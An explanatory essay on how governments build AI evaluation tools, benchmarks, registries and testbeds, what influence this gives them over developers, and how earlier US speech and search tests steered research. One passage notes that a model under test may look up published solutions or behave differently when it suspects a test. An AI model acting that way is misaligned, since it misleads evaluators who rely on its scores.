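# Government-Built AI Evaluation Infrastructure as a Lever over AI Development

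## What governments build to test AI models

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers evaluate their models during training and publish some of the scores at release. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let people compare one model with another. Universities and companies wrote most of the well-known benchmarks, but the European Union and the governments of the United Kingdom, the United States and China now also write or fund testing software, hold test data that developers never see, and run computers for testing.

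Much of this is unglamorous engineering, and governments release a good deal of it for free. It matters politically because a government that owns the tests everyone uses may gain some influence over what developers measure, and perhaps over what they train their models to do, even where it has no legal power over the developers.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote Inspect, free software for running evaluations. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect uses a couple of dozen lines of code to test AI models on a "capture the flag" challenge, a computer security exercise in which the player explores a computer system to find a hidden string of text, the flag.

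The test starts with a dataset. Each entry pairs an input, here a challenge's text and files, with a target, the correct flag. The model also receives a prompt with its role as a capture-the-flag player, the flag's format, and instructions to explore the system and submit what it finds.

A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator gives it tools, here for running shell commands and Python programs. To run them, Inspect starts a sandbox, an isolated container that keeps the model's code away from the rest of the evaluator's systems, and copies the challenge files into it. The model then repeatedly reasons, runs a command and reads the output. The tutorial caps the exchange at 30 messages and allows three attempts at the answer. The evaluator chooses both limits, and allowing only one attempt could lower the same model's score on the same challenges.

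This task is easy to score because the scorer only has to look for the correct flag in the submitted answer. If the task were to give security advice, a correct answer could be worded in many ways, and evaluators would usually have an AI model grade it. Inspect's ready-made grader has the model under test grade its own answers unless the user names another model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its 2026 *Best Practice* guidance to check AI graders against human judgements on a sample of answers.

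Suppose the dataset has 100 challenges and the model solves 60. If those 100 are a random sample from a larger pool of similar challenges, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of challenges. That gives √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. With this much uncertainty, another model that solves 65 has not clearly done better.

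For someone who cares only about these 100 challenges, the uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers between runs, not from how the challenges were drawn from the pool. The model might solve 58 next time and 63 the time after, so evaluators run each challenge several times. The US standards agency NIST treats accuracy on a fixed set and accuracy on the wider population as quantities that need separate calculations, ExecutiveGov reports. For these calculations, NIST favours generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models. It tested them on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and says that in many cases they quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

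Evaluators usually adjust a prompt's wording and settings to bring out what the model can do, a process they call elicitation. If they tune the prompt on the test items, the model's score on those items will overstate its ability. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the data. As a rule of thumb, it suggests a handful of items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 challenges, that might mean 5, 70 and 25. If the model solves 15 of the final 25, its score is 60%, but the confidence interval runs from about 41% to 79%, wider than if all 100 challenges were used for scoring. Tuning uses up data, which is one reason large datasets are useful.

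The score can also mislead for reasons that no formula can detect. The model may refuse to hack anything and score zero even if it has the skill. It may look up a published solution if it has internet access. It may also behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. Inspect therefore logs each run, and evaluators read the logs or use another program to scan them for refusals and cheating.

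### What a government can own

Each part of this exercise can have a different owner, and some parts carry much more control than others.

An evaluation framework is the software that runs a test. AISI owns one called Inspect, and decides how its dataset, solver (the part that puts the question to the model) and scorer fit together, what the logs record and what the default settings are. AISI controls little beyond that. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and alter the code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* page shows users how to swap the solver or override a test's options when they run it. Users also choose the challenges and the model, so a developer can use Inspect without measuring anything the British government cares about. AISI can still require Inspect for evaluations submitted to its own collections.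 The UK AI Safety Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which carries the name AISI used until February 2025, requires any evaluation submitted to AISI's autonomous-systems suite to be built in Inspect.

A benchmark's owner picks the 100 challenges and the rule for passing them, and so decides, in effect, what "hacking ability" means to everyone who quotes the score. Users control the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, so two companies can honestly report different scores for the same model. Once the owner publishes the challenges, they can end up in a model's training data, either deliberately or because a developer collected them with other web data, which researchers call contamination.

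The remedy is to sequester the data, so that the tester keeps the test items and runs the models itself. In AITE, a voluntary US programme that NIST (2026) set out in July, outside organisations each supply a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it, and developers submit models for NIST to test. NIST chooses which data providers to take on in the early phases, and it scores the models on each task with the same data and metrics. Developers decide whether to enter and which model to submit, but have little say after that. Classifying a test restricts access further, to people with clearance. Mullick (2026) reports that a US order of June 2026 creates classified benchmarks for advanced models.

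Testing some abilities takes more than a list of questions. It requires a testbed, which is a controlled environment with its own equipment and data. The sandbox in the hacking example is a simple testbed. A larger one might copy a company's whole network, with working defences and simulated staff. The owner decides how realistic the testbed is and who can use it, and users bring the system they want to test.

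The loosest form of ownership is a benchmark registry, a maintained list that records where each benchmark is kept and which version to run. Inspect has one in its companion project, Inspect Evals. Since 8 May 2026, according to the project's *About the Register*, developers of new evaluations have kept the code in their own repositories and submitted a short file that points to it. The four conditions for listing are technical. For example, an evaluation must depend on Inspect and fix the versions of any outside files it uses. Most quality checks inform users without blocking a listing, though the maintainers are considering baseline standards for admission. Developers keep full control of their tasks, while the registry's owner controls which evaluations are easy to find and which version users run if they follow the instructions.

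A leaderboard ranks models by score. Its owner chooses the metric and which models qualify, and readers interpret the ranking for themselves. NIST plans to publish one for AITE, its evaluation of AI technology, with each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST warns that readers should not expect results on its few initial tasks to carry over to new ones, and that nobody should present the results as an endorsement.

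Finally, governments provide computing power and secure rooms for work on sensitive models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides the institute's set-up into five layers, one of which includes Inspect. The others isolate untrusted code, audit calls to model providers and track their cost, give researchers a place to work, and supply enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). Whoever owns these facilities decides which models to test first and who may enter. A government with its own computers can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but to test a closed model it depends on the access the developer grants, however good its equipment.

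### How a test could change what a developer does

Governments exert their gentlest influence by making evaluation easier. Teams that attempt serious evaluation tend to build their sandboxes and audit systems from scratch, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its own away because, it says, sharing "lowers the barrier" for others. Ready-made tools also slightly affect which tests evaluators choose. The International Network suggests that evaluators begin with a survey of public benchmarks, and mentions that the evaluation frameworks Inspect and Moonshot come with many already installed. A benchmark that takes one command to run will probably be run more often than one that takes a week to set up. In the same guidance, the Network warns that evaluators who decide to automate grading drift towards abilities that a machine can score.

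Public rankings influence developers through reputation. A developer ranked near the bottom for defence against hacking may lose customers or simply dislike being there, and either gives it a reason to improve its score.

Government tests can improve a model even if the results stay private. Testers examine the model before release and tell the developer what they found, so its engineers can fix faults before the public gets access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had worked voluntarily with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to test and strengthen their safeguards. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, was renamed CAISSI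 in autumn 2026.

A government's testing methods can also become part of a technical standard. NIST has been preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing, a preliminary text that it wants to align with the international standards of ISO and IEC. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance that is voluntary for developers and also meant to inform buyers of AI systems. Buyers can write a standard into contracts, and regulators can adopt parts of it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. Rules like these govern how developers test without necessarily setting a passing score.

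A gate makes market access, procurement or release depend on the test result. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government procures models for its USAi platform. This would be a gate if the agency rejected models that tested badly. Early government access to a model is not a gate by itself. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that officials have no authority to approve or block a launch under the US framework of June 2026. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's AI safety regime.

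### Measuring and optimising

A government test can change what a developer measures without changing its models. For example, a developer might run the government's hacking challenges on every new model and print the score in its release notes, but build the same models it would have built anyway. The test changes what the developer optimises, and therefore the models, once managers set a target for the score, engineers write practice challenges for training, and the company ships whichever candidate model solves more challenges.

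A list of companies that use Inspect is evidence that governments influence how AI models are measured, but it does not establish that they influence what companies optimise models for. To show an effect on optimisation, one would want to see training data, internal targets or a decision to delay a release, and companies seldom publish these.

People who see a score every week tend to want to change it, so measuring a capability can lead to optimising for it without anyone planning to. They may not change it in the direction the government wants. A government may test hacking ability because it fears the skill, while a company that sells a security product may treat the same test as a list of things to teach its model.

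Cheaper tools mainly affect measurement. Rankings and gates reward high scores, which gives developers a reason to optimise for them. Private feedback can affect the model more directly, because an engineer can fix a flaw that testers found, with no score involved.

If developers optimise for a score, the model may become better at finding security holes in general, or only at challenges that resemble the test. The second outcome is overfitting, where the score rises without a matching improvement in ability. AITE keeps its test data secret before the evaluation, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* presents as its advantage over conventional public benchmarks. This prevents developers from training on the exact items, but those who know the type of task can still train on similar ones.

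The four governments have chosen differently among these tools, and they differ too in whether a developer may decline to take part.

| Jurisdiction | Main body | Main tools | Is participation voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI | Inspect; Inspect Evals registry; testing before release | Yes |
| United States | NIST, including CAISI | AITE; classified benchmarks; testing guidance | Yes |
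| China | CAICT, a research body under the industry ministry | Test platforms | Yes for CAICT's platforms; a separate safety assessment is mandatory |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Tests by contractors, in support of the AI Act | Not where the Office uses its legal powers |

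## Three views of what government tests can achieve

People disagree about how much a government gains by owning AI tests. Some think companies will not supply good tests, because they are a public good, and that whoever does supply them can steer the field. Others expect developers to take the free software and keep pursuing the scores that customers and investors reward. A third group fears that official tests will have too much influence, because everyone will optimise for one measure and companies or ministers will learn to manipulate it.

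Few authors defend any of these views about government tests specifically. Most write about AI benchmarks in general, and several make arguments that support more than one view.

### Tests as a public good

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own infrastructure for measuring AI. They pointed out that governments managed the economy with regular inflation figures but learned about AI mainly from occasional meetings of experts. They argued that outside bodies could do some of the measuring, but that the government should set the objectives and keep control of the core datasets and search tools, so that the results fit the decisions it has to make and its staff build technical skill. It could then rank AI products to encourage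 the good ones and use the measurements to decide which research to fund.

Whittlestone and Clark also warned that if governments stayed out, the private sector would pay for measures that serve "narrow commercial interests rather than broad, civic interests". They expected governments to test products any customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to companies. Britain's AISI has since gone further by testing some models before release.

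*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a standard argument from economics to explain why the market would not supply good tests by itself. A benchmark that has become a public standard is a public good, because one group's use of it does not interfere with another's and people who never paid for it still benefit. The organisation that writes the benchmark pays the experts, while regulators, buyers and researchers get most of the value.

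In their model, B is the benchmark's validity, V(B) is the value of that validity to society, and C(I) is the cost of investing an amount I in it. Society does best if the producer chooses I to maximise V(B) − C(I). A private producer captures only a share α of the value, so it maximises αV(B) − C(I) and invests less. Suppose another £100,000 spent on hard new questions would be worth £300,000 to everyone who relies on the scores. A company that captures a fifth of this would earn only £60,000, so it would not spend the £100,000.

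The conclusion holds if α is below 1, which is hard to dispute. How far below 1 it is matters more for policy, but Esposito and Zhang list α among the things nobody has yet measured.

Esposito and Zhang expect the shortage to get worse as models improve. A question separates the best models only if it is about as hard as they can manage, because they all solve an easier one and all fail a much harder one. Testers therefore need increasingly hard questions, which fewer people can write. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. For the hardest quarter of tasks, the premium over the experts' usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter. This is decent evidence that the expertise is scarce, but weaker evidence that companies spend too little on it,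 since these are private buyers paying extra to get it.

To remedy this, they propose publicly funded institutes, modelled on NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, that would write and renew the hardest tests. The law would protect these institutes from the companies whose models they test.

All this would justify paying for tests even if nobody changed a model because of them. A more ambitious claim is that tests steer the field. Bommasani (2022) makes this claim about language research in *Evaluation for Change*, calling evaluation "a force for driving change". A test defines what a system should do, which gives scattered researchers a common goal. Bommasani therefore judges a test both by how accurately it measures and by whether the field moves in the direction its creators wanted. He suggests ways to attract users, such as running the test as a shared task at a conference or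 offering prizes, as Netflix did for film recommendations.

Governments can afford both, and at least one has done something similar before. According to *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), from the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA helped turn AI researchers away from disputes about the nature of intelligence and towards measurable progress on set tasks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method that grew out of such contests. The data are split in two, and competitors do whatever they like with the training half and are ranked by how their models perform on the test half.

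Bommasani argues that a test has power only because other people adopt it, which its creator cannot do for them. Advocates of government tests tend to overlook this condition.

### Tests as a service

Sceptics point out that Inspect's users choose their own tests, so a developer can adopt the software and still advertise whichever scores help sell the model.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the best evidence on what developers advertise. It identifies 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Of the people who wrote these benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry, 39.0% in academia and only 0.4% for a government. For benchmarks published in 2025, the government share was 0.1%. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for safety problems or bias. The most frequently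 mentioned benchmark, AIME 2025, consists of problems from an American mathematics competition and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

Developers don't seem to want a common set of benchmarks either. Of the benchmarks in their announcements, 63.2% were mentioned by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Developers also disagreed about what the same test measures. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but developers presented it as a programming test only 53.7% of the time. Some called it a reasoning test, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at one point used it to show "cost-efficient intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work mostly as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product in the market.

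Criticism of a test made little difference. Humanity's Last Exam is a popular set of very hard questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 came after the report. Developers who ignore evidence that a test is faulty may also ignore a government's assurance that its own test is sound.

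These figures are better evidence about marketing than about training, since a government test could matter a good deal to a developer's engineers and never appear in a press release. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers usually report safety tests, and had no access to companies' internal tests. They also sorted authors by employer, so a university benchmark that a government paid for counts as academic. Their data end in 2025, before NIST launched AITE.

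Bommasani gives a different reason for doubt, although he would like tests to matter more. In 2022 he thought that money, computing power and engineering staff shaped language model research far more than evaluation did. The developers of 30 prominent language models had on average tested them on only 17.9% of the scenarios in HELM, a broad test suite from Stanford. Tests can hardly direct research when developers do not use the same ones. The comparison is now four years old, but the fragmentation that Baack and colleagues found in 2025 looks similar.

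Sceptics can still think a free tool is worth its cost because it saves evaluators work. They doubt only that it gives the government any influence over what a company builds.

### Tests as a hazard

Both those who fear state control and those who hope for it think that tests are powerful. Those who fear it worry about what happens to everything the tests don't cover.

Lotfi and colleagues, including the computer scientists Peter Norvig and Arvind Narayanan, borrow the idea of exaptation from biology. A trait that evolved for one purpose can later become decisive for another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can find new uses in the same way if somebody preserves them while they look useless. They argue that once a single rule determines what counts as progress, "ideas that do not fit it have nowhere to persist".

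Their best example is the neural network, the technology behind nearly all current AI. In the late 1990s, a rival method, the support vector machine, looked stronger on benchmarks, and researchers moved to it. In machine translation, researchers had similarly tried neural approaches by 1997, but statistical methods kept scoring higher on the accepted tests for many years, partly because the researchers who used them had spent so long tuning them.

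The argument applies especially to safety. People can check whether a system has recognised a face correctly, but they have to agree on criteria before they can judge whether it is "safe" or "aligned". Lotfi and colleagues think the field has not explored enough to settle those criteria. A government that publishes an official safety score settles them anyway, at least for the developers who need to pass.

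The history is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it first appears. Neural networks regained their standing in 2012 by winning on a benchmark, ImageNet, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark results eventually showed the value of neural translation too. Nobody can say how much sooner either would have succeeded in a field with fewer shared tests. Computers were also much slower in the 1990s, which would have held neural networks back under any system of evaluation. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they want several kinds of evaluation used side by side, along with funding and publication venues for work that no current test can compare.

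In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) focus more on who sets the test. Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they argue that people who define an influential benchmark set the goals of everyone else's work. Most popular benchmarks for language models, for instance, are in English, and several lean towards facts about the West. Since good data cost money, a developer has little reason to collect text from regions the test doesn't cover. Researchers who specialise in neglected languages get less recognition, however good their work is, and people who speak those languages get worse models. All of this can result from many choices that each look reasonable, without anyone intending it.

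Branford and Kraft doubt that anyone can fully repair benchmarking, which they think may always be "prone to capture". They mainly criticize wealthy AI companies, though, and they ask regulators to provide places and infrastructure where the people affected can debate how to evaluate a system for a particular use, and reopen that debate as conditions change. Their argument opposes a single official score but arguably supports some kinds of government infrastructure. A registry that lists many tests from many authors comes closer to what they want than a national leaderboard does.

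Esposito and Zhang, who advocate public testing, give the clearest account of how a company might skew a test. They suppose that a company can spend effort ℓ on influencing how much weight the test's designers give each question. The weight becomes ω = ω₀ + λℓa, where ω₀ is the weight without any influence, a records whether the question suits the company's strengths, and λ is how easily the designers give way. A company gains more from this effort when λ is high, and when more money or reputation depends on the score. It can also influence the test without changing the numerical weights, by pressing the designers to include abilities in which it excels, leave out others, or retire a question that has become embarrassing.

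This is a difficulty for the public-good case, because whatever a government does to make its test matter, such as buying only from companies that score well, also gives companies more reason to bend the test in their favor. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping λ low by making the testing institute independent of the companies.

The model covers only companies, but the reasoning extends to ministers. A minister may want a national company to look good, or may not want an alarming result in the week of a big investment announcement. If the testers are civil servants, the minister may be able to instruct them, whereas a company would have to lobby. Moving a test from industry into government could therefore reduce companies' influence over the results while increasing that of politicians.

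### Dividing 100 units of effort

Much of this dispute is about what developers get rewarded for, which a small model can make precise. The model is based on Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an economics paper about workers who have several duties. One example in the paper is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right, because when important duties are hard to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus.

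What follows is an illustration, with invented numbers. A developer has 100 units of effort to divide between capability, which wins customers, and security, which a government test measures. It puts e₁ units into capability and e₂ into security, and chooses them to maximise

w₁√e₁ + w₂√e₂, with e₁ + e₂ = 100.

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the rewards for each goal. The square roots mean that the first units of effort on a goal achieve more than later ones do. An extra unit on capability brings in w₁/(2√e₁), and an extra unit on security brings in w₂/(2√e₂). The developer shifts effort until these are equal, which gives

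e₁/e₂ = (w₁/w₂)².

Effort is therefore proportional to the square of the weight. If capability has a weight of 3 and security a weight of 1, the ratio of effort is 9 to 1, and security gets 10 of the 100 units.

| Case | Weights (capability, security) | Effort on capability | Effort on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3, 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Government gives away a testing tool | 3, 1 | 90 | 10 |
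| Buyers begin to reward the security score | 3, 2 | 69 | 31 |
| Customers reward capability half as much | 1.5, 1 | 69 | 31 |

The free tool changes nothing in the table because it makes security easier to measure but doesn't increase the developer's reward for improving it. It may still save some work. If the developer previously put 4 of its 100 units into writing test software, it had 96 left for the two goals, and security got 9.6 of them. With the free tool, security gets 10, a gain of 0.4. If someone rewards the score enough to raise security's weight from 1 to 2, security gains about 21 units.

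That someone could be a procurement office, an insurer, a regulator, or customers who read a public ranking. The last row shows the effect of weakening the reward for the competing task instead, an option Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss for employers. Only the ratio of the two weights matters here, so halving the reward for capability has the same effect as doubling the reward for security.

People who see tests as a public good expect an official score to raise w₂, while sceptics expect no change. Those who fear the tests also expect w₂ to rise, but point to what the developer gives up in return. The developer may give up more than capability, because it would also put less effort into a third goal that nobody measures.

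The gain in security may also be smaller than it looks if the developer overfits to the test. Esposito and Zhang treat overfitting as a separate kind of effort. If two thirds of the 31 units go into training the model on the format of the government's challenges, real security work gets about 10 units, the same as before anyone rewarded it, while capability work still loses 21.

The illustration leaves out a good deal. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers dislike risk and their employer sees only noisy measurements of what they do, so the employer designs the contract to account for both. In the illustration, the score is exact and nobody designs the weights. The developer has no rivals and a fixed amount of effort, whereas a real developer could hire more security staff. The two goals compete for every unit of effort, although in practice a more capable model may also be better at recognising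 an attack. The squares in the result come from the square roots in the assumption about diminishing returns. A different assumption would give different numbers, but effort would still move towards the goal whose reward had risen.

### Four questions on which the views part

Anyone who believes that a government can steer AI for the public good by owning tests must accept four claims: that adopting a tool changes what a developer measures, that measuring something changes how the developer trains its models, that tests stay valid once developers optimise for them, and that the owner of a test can stay independent. Sceptics about tooling reject the first or the second claim. People who fear state control mostly accept both but reject one or both of the others. If the sceptics are right, the hopes and the fears are both exaggerated.

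The best evidence on the first question would be a comparison of the tests a developer ran before and after adopting a tool with those run over the same period by a similar developer that did not adopt it. The tool has changed what adopters measure if they begin to run the government's tests or drop other tests to make room for them, but not if they just load their old tests into the new software. Outsiders could get partial evidence by repeating Baack and colleagues' count for 2025, adding model cards, and checking whether more government tests appear.

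Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether measurement changes training. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers may run benchmarks regularly while they build a model, so scores can reach engineers in time to influence it. Without companies' internal targets and training data, the best evidence on whether engineers act on the scores comes from comparing abilities. Once a government announces a test of one ability, researchers can check whether it improves faster than a similar ability that the government does not test, and whether it improves most at companies that sell to the government. Even then, a test may get credit for progress that would have happened without it, because governments tend to test abilities that are already advancing quickly. Bommasani concedes that it is difficult to know how research would have gone without a famous benchmark.

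A total score is not enough to judge whether a test is valid. Newer models may do better on a benchmark because they are more capable or because of contamination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore calls on evaluators to publish each question with the model's answer, its score and the test conditions. To show that this is practical, it presents OpenEval, a database of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. With such records, an analyst can compare a model's results on old questions and new ones of similar difficulty. If the improvement disappears on the new questions, the developer has probably overfitted to the test. If it persists, and users also find the model better at the real task, the test is still valid. A government that relies on secret questions cannot publish them while they are in use, but it could do so after retiring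 them.

Keeping test questions secret does not guarantee validity either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, and compared each model's scores with how well it met the needs of the customers closest to each benchmark. Switching every benchmark from public to hidden questions narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three.

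One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning that mainly measured medical knowledge. Its hidden version gave more credit for general reasoning, and the simulated developers happened to be strong in that, so scores rose while customers were no better off. In a control run, the hidden questions gave each ability the same credit as the public ones, and no consistent pattern appeared. If this result carries over to real markets, a government should check that its hidden questions measure what it has publicly described.

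That condition is very uncertain. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmark weights themselves and present the result as a hypothesis to test. They also built the link from scores to research spending into the simulation, so it provides no evidence on whether real developers respond that way.

Outsiders can partly check a test's independence by looking at who appoints and pays the testers, whether questions changed after a company complained or a new minister arrived, and whether the test's owner has ever published a result that embarrassed a national company or its own government. Esposito and Zhang recommend that owners keep live questions secret but disclose how they choose them, who writes them, how they check for leaks and when they retire them. Outsiders could then look for favouritism without seeing the questions. A clean record is stronger evidence of independence when sales or regulatory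 approval depend on the scores, because otherwise nobody has much reason to bias the test.

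## What earlier government tests did to speech, search and face recognition

The US government has tested speech recognition, text search and face recognition software for decades. The software improved enormously over that time, but computers also became faster and companies found customers who would pay for better products, so the improvement alone is little evidence that the tests helped. A better way to judge their effect is to look at why researchers took the tests seriously and what they did differently as a result.

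### Speech recognition

Speech researchers accepted government tests because they needed the money. Church (2017) recalls in *Emerging trends* that American funding had stopped after the engineer John Pierce criticised the field for glamour and deceit. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne of the defence agency DARPA restored the funding by building his programme around evaluation.

Researchers now call this approach the common task method. Every group trains its system on the same recordings. A neutral body holds back other recordings for the test, and everyone uses the same error measure. The sponsor funds the groups that take part and can see from the scores whether the funding is leading to progress.

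An early round, in March 1987, was small and not very secure. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) sets out the rules, which Pallett wrote at the National Bureau of Standards, renamed NIST the following year. Texas Instruments had recorded people reading sentences on naval topics from a list of 2,200 written by BBN, a research contractor. About half the recordings were for training and the rest for testing. For systems meant to understand any speaker, the Bureau picked 100 test sentences, ten from each of ten people, and sent them to BBN and Carnegie Mellon University a few weeks before the results were due.

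The two groups ran and scored the test themselves. The rules barred them from tuning their systems on the test sentences but let them rerun the test to compare algorithms, which Pallett conceded amounted to training on it. Both groups also had the full list of 2,200 sentences, and some of their grammars already fit those sentences. Volunteers also visited each laboratory to read sentences aloud, and the systems processed only three to five sentences in half an hour.

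The standard measure in the field is the word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the words that the system got wrong (substitutions, S), missed (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). If the correct transcript has N words,

word error rate = (S + D + I)/N.

Suppose a speaker says "list the three ships that left Hong-Kong on Monday morning". That is ten words, because the 1987 rules treated Hong Kong as one. The system writes "list three chips that had left Hong-Kong on Monday morning". It missed "the", changed "ships" to "chips" and added "had", so its word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. Missing "the" counts as much as writing "chips" for "ships", although only the second error would confuse a naval officer.

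Small choices by the test's owner affect such scores. For single words, the 1987 rules required only the share correctly recognised, which is 80% here, so the extra "had" did not have to count against the system. The counts also depend on how the scorer lines up the two texts. Fisher and Fiscus's *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation* describes NIST's later work on improving this alignment.

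The tests changed how researchers worked. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) relays the linguist Mark Liberman's recollections of this change. Some researchers complained at first that the constant tests treated them like schoolchildren. Before long, people who had objected to two tests a year were testing themselves every hour. Many groups joined without DARPA funding because they valued the community around the tests. This is one man's account, but it describes researchers starting to optimise for what the government measured, which is the step that sceptics about government tooling doubt.

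DARPA also strongly influenced what researchers optimised. After five years it replaced the naval sentences with a harder collection, which *CSR Corpus Development* (Doddington) presents as a basis for work on unlimited vocabulary and spontaneous speech. Tests on broadcast news followed, and *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest word error rate fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists rounds from 2002 to 2009 that covered news, phone calls and meetings, included some speech in Mandarin and Arabic, and tested whether systems could work out who spoke when. In 2020 NIST ran a challenge that grew out of a programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It covered languages for which little recorded speech exists, and few companies would have started with those.

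Church and Hestness describe "Godfrey's gap", named after the researcher Jack Godfrey, who noticed that systems did much better in academic contests than on the real tasks that government and industry cared about. They blame much of the gap on the assumption that training and test data come from the same population, when real users keep talking about new things in new ways. The 1987 test had a narrower population than most. Seven of its ten speakers were men, and all nine whose race is listed in Pallett's table were white. A team that tuned its system to those voices would have learned little about how it handled other people's.

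Church and Hestness believe that only a programme built around such tests could have won funding in America at the time. If they are right, the tests' most important effect was to give the people who controlled the budget a reason to trust researchers again. However, Church and Hestness also associate the revival of data-driven methods in the 1990s with IBM and AT&T's Bell Labs, which had money of their own. Industry could also organise common tests, as computer makers did with SPEC, a shared hardware benchmark, from 1988. Speech recognition would probably have improved without the government tests, though with fewer university groups involved and with results that were harder to compare.

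### Text search

Around 1990, the largest collection that search researchers commonly used held about 12,000 documents, far fewer than a commercial database. DIALOG, a company that sold database searches, had turned down statistical methods from Gerard Salton, a leading academic in the field, because nobody had tested them on large collections. This account comes from *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), a study that NIST commissioned.

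NIST's Donna Harman put together a collection of about 750,000 documents for DARPA in 1991, again at Wayne's request, and persuaded the agency to share it. The following year NIST used it for the first Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, an annual contest and workshop. Participation grew from 25 organisations that year to 117 by 2005, then fell to 56 by 2008.

Scoring a search system requires knowing which documents it should have found, but nobody could read 750,000 documents for every query. NIST used a shortcut called pooling, which the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones had devised in the 1970s but lacked the funds to carry out. Each group ran the queries through its own system and returned a ranked list. NIST merged the top 100 documents from every list, and assessors judged whether each one was relevant. NIST hired former intelligence analysts as assessors for many of the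 contests.

With 25 systems, the assessors had at most 2,500 documents to read per query, and fewer when the lists overlapped. Documents outside the pool usually count as irrelevant, so a new system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that all the earlier ones missed.

Many of the contests used a score called average precision. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and the scorer calculates it at each relevant document in the ranked list. If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 0.75. A system that ranked them first and second would score 1. The scorer then averages these scores over all the queries.

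Search systems improved. Rowe and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, who tested successive years' improvements on the original 1992 collection. They found that most systems had improved significantly and that their own had gained 20–25% a year on one of the two main tasks. Because the collection stayed the same, easier questions cannot explain the gains, although researchers' familiarity with it after five years may have contributed. Some of the work also reached products. The search engine Inktomi grew out of a formula in a TREC paper, and NIST's *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology* includes a passage in which IBM credits TREC with improvements to its products.

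Rowe and colleagues tried to put a dollar value on TREC. They first considered asking researchers how much more they would have spent without it, but the researchers struggled to say. Many, particularly in companies, thought they would have worked on something else. This made the method unworkable, but it is good evidence that TREC steered research, and better evidence than the dollar figure the study eventually produced.

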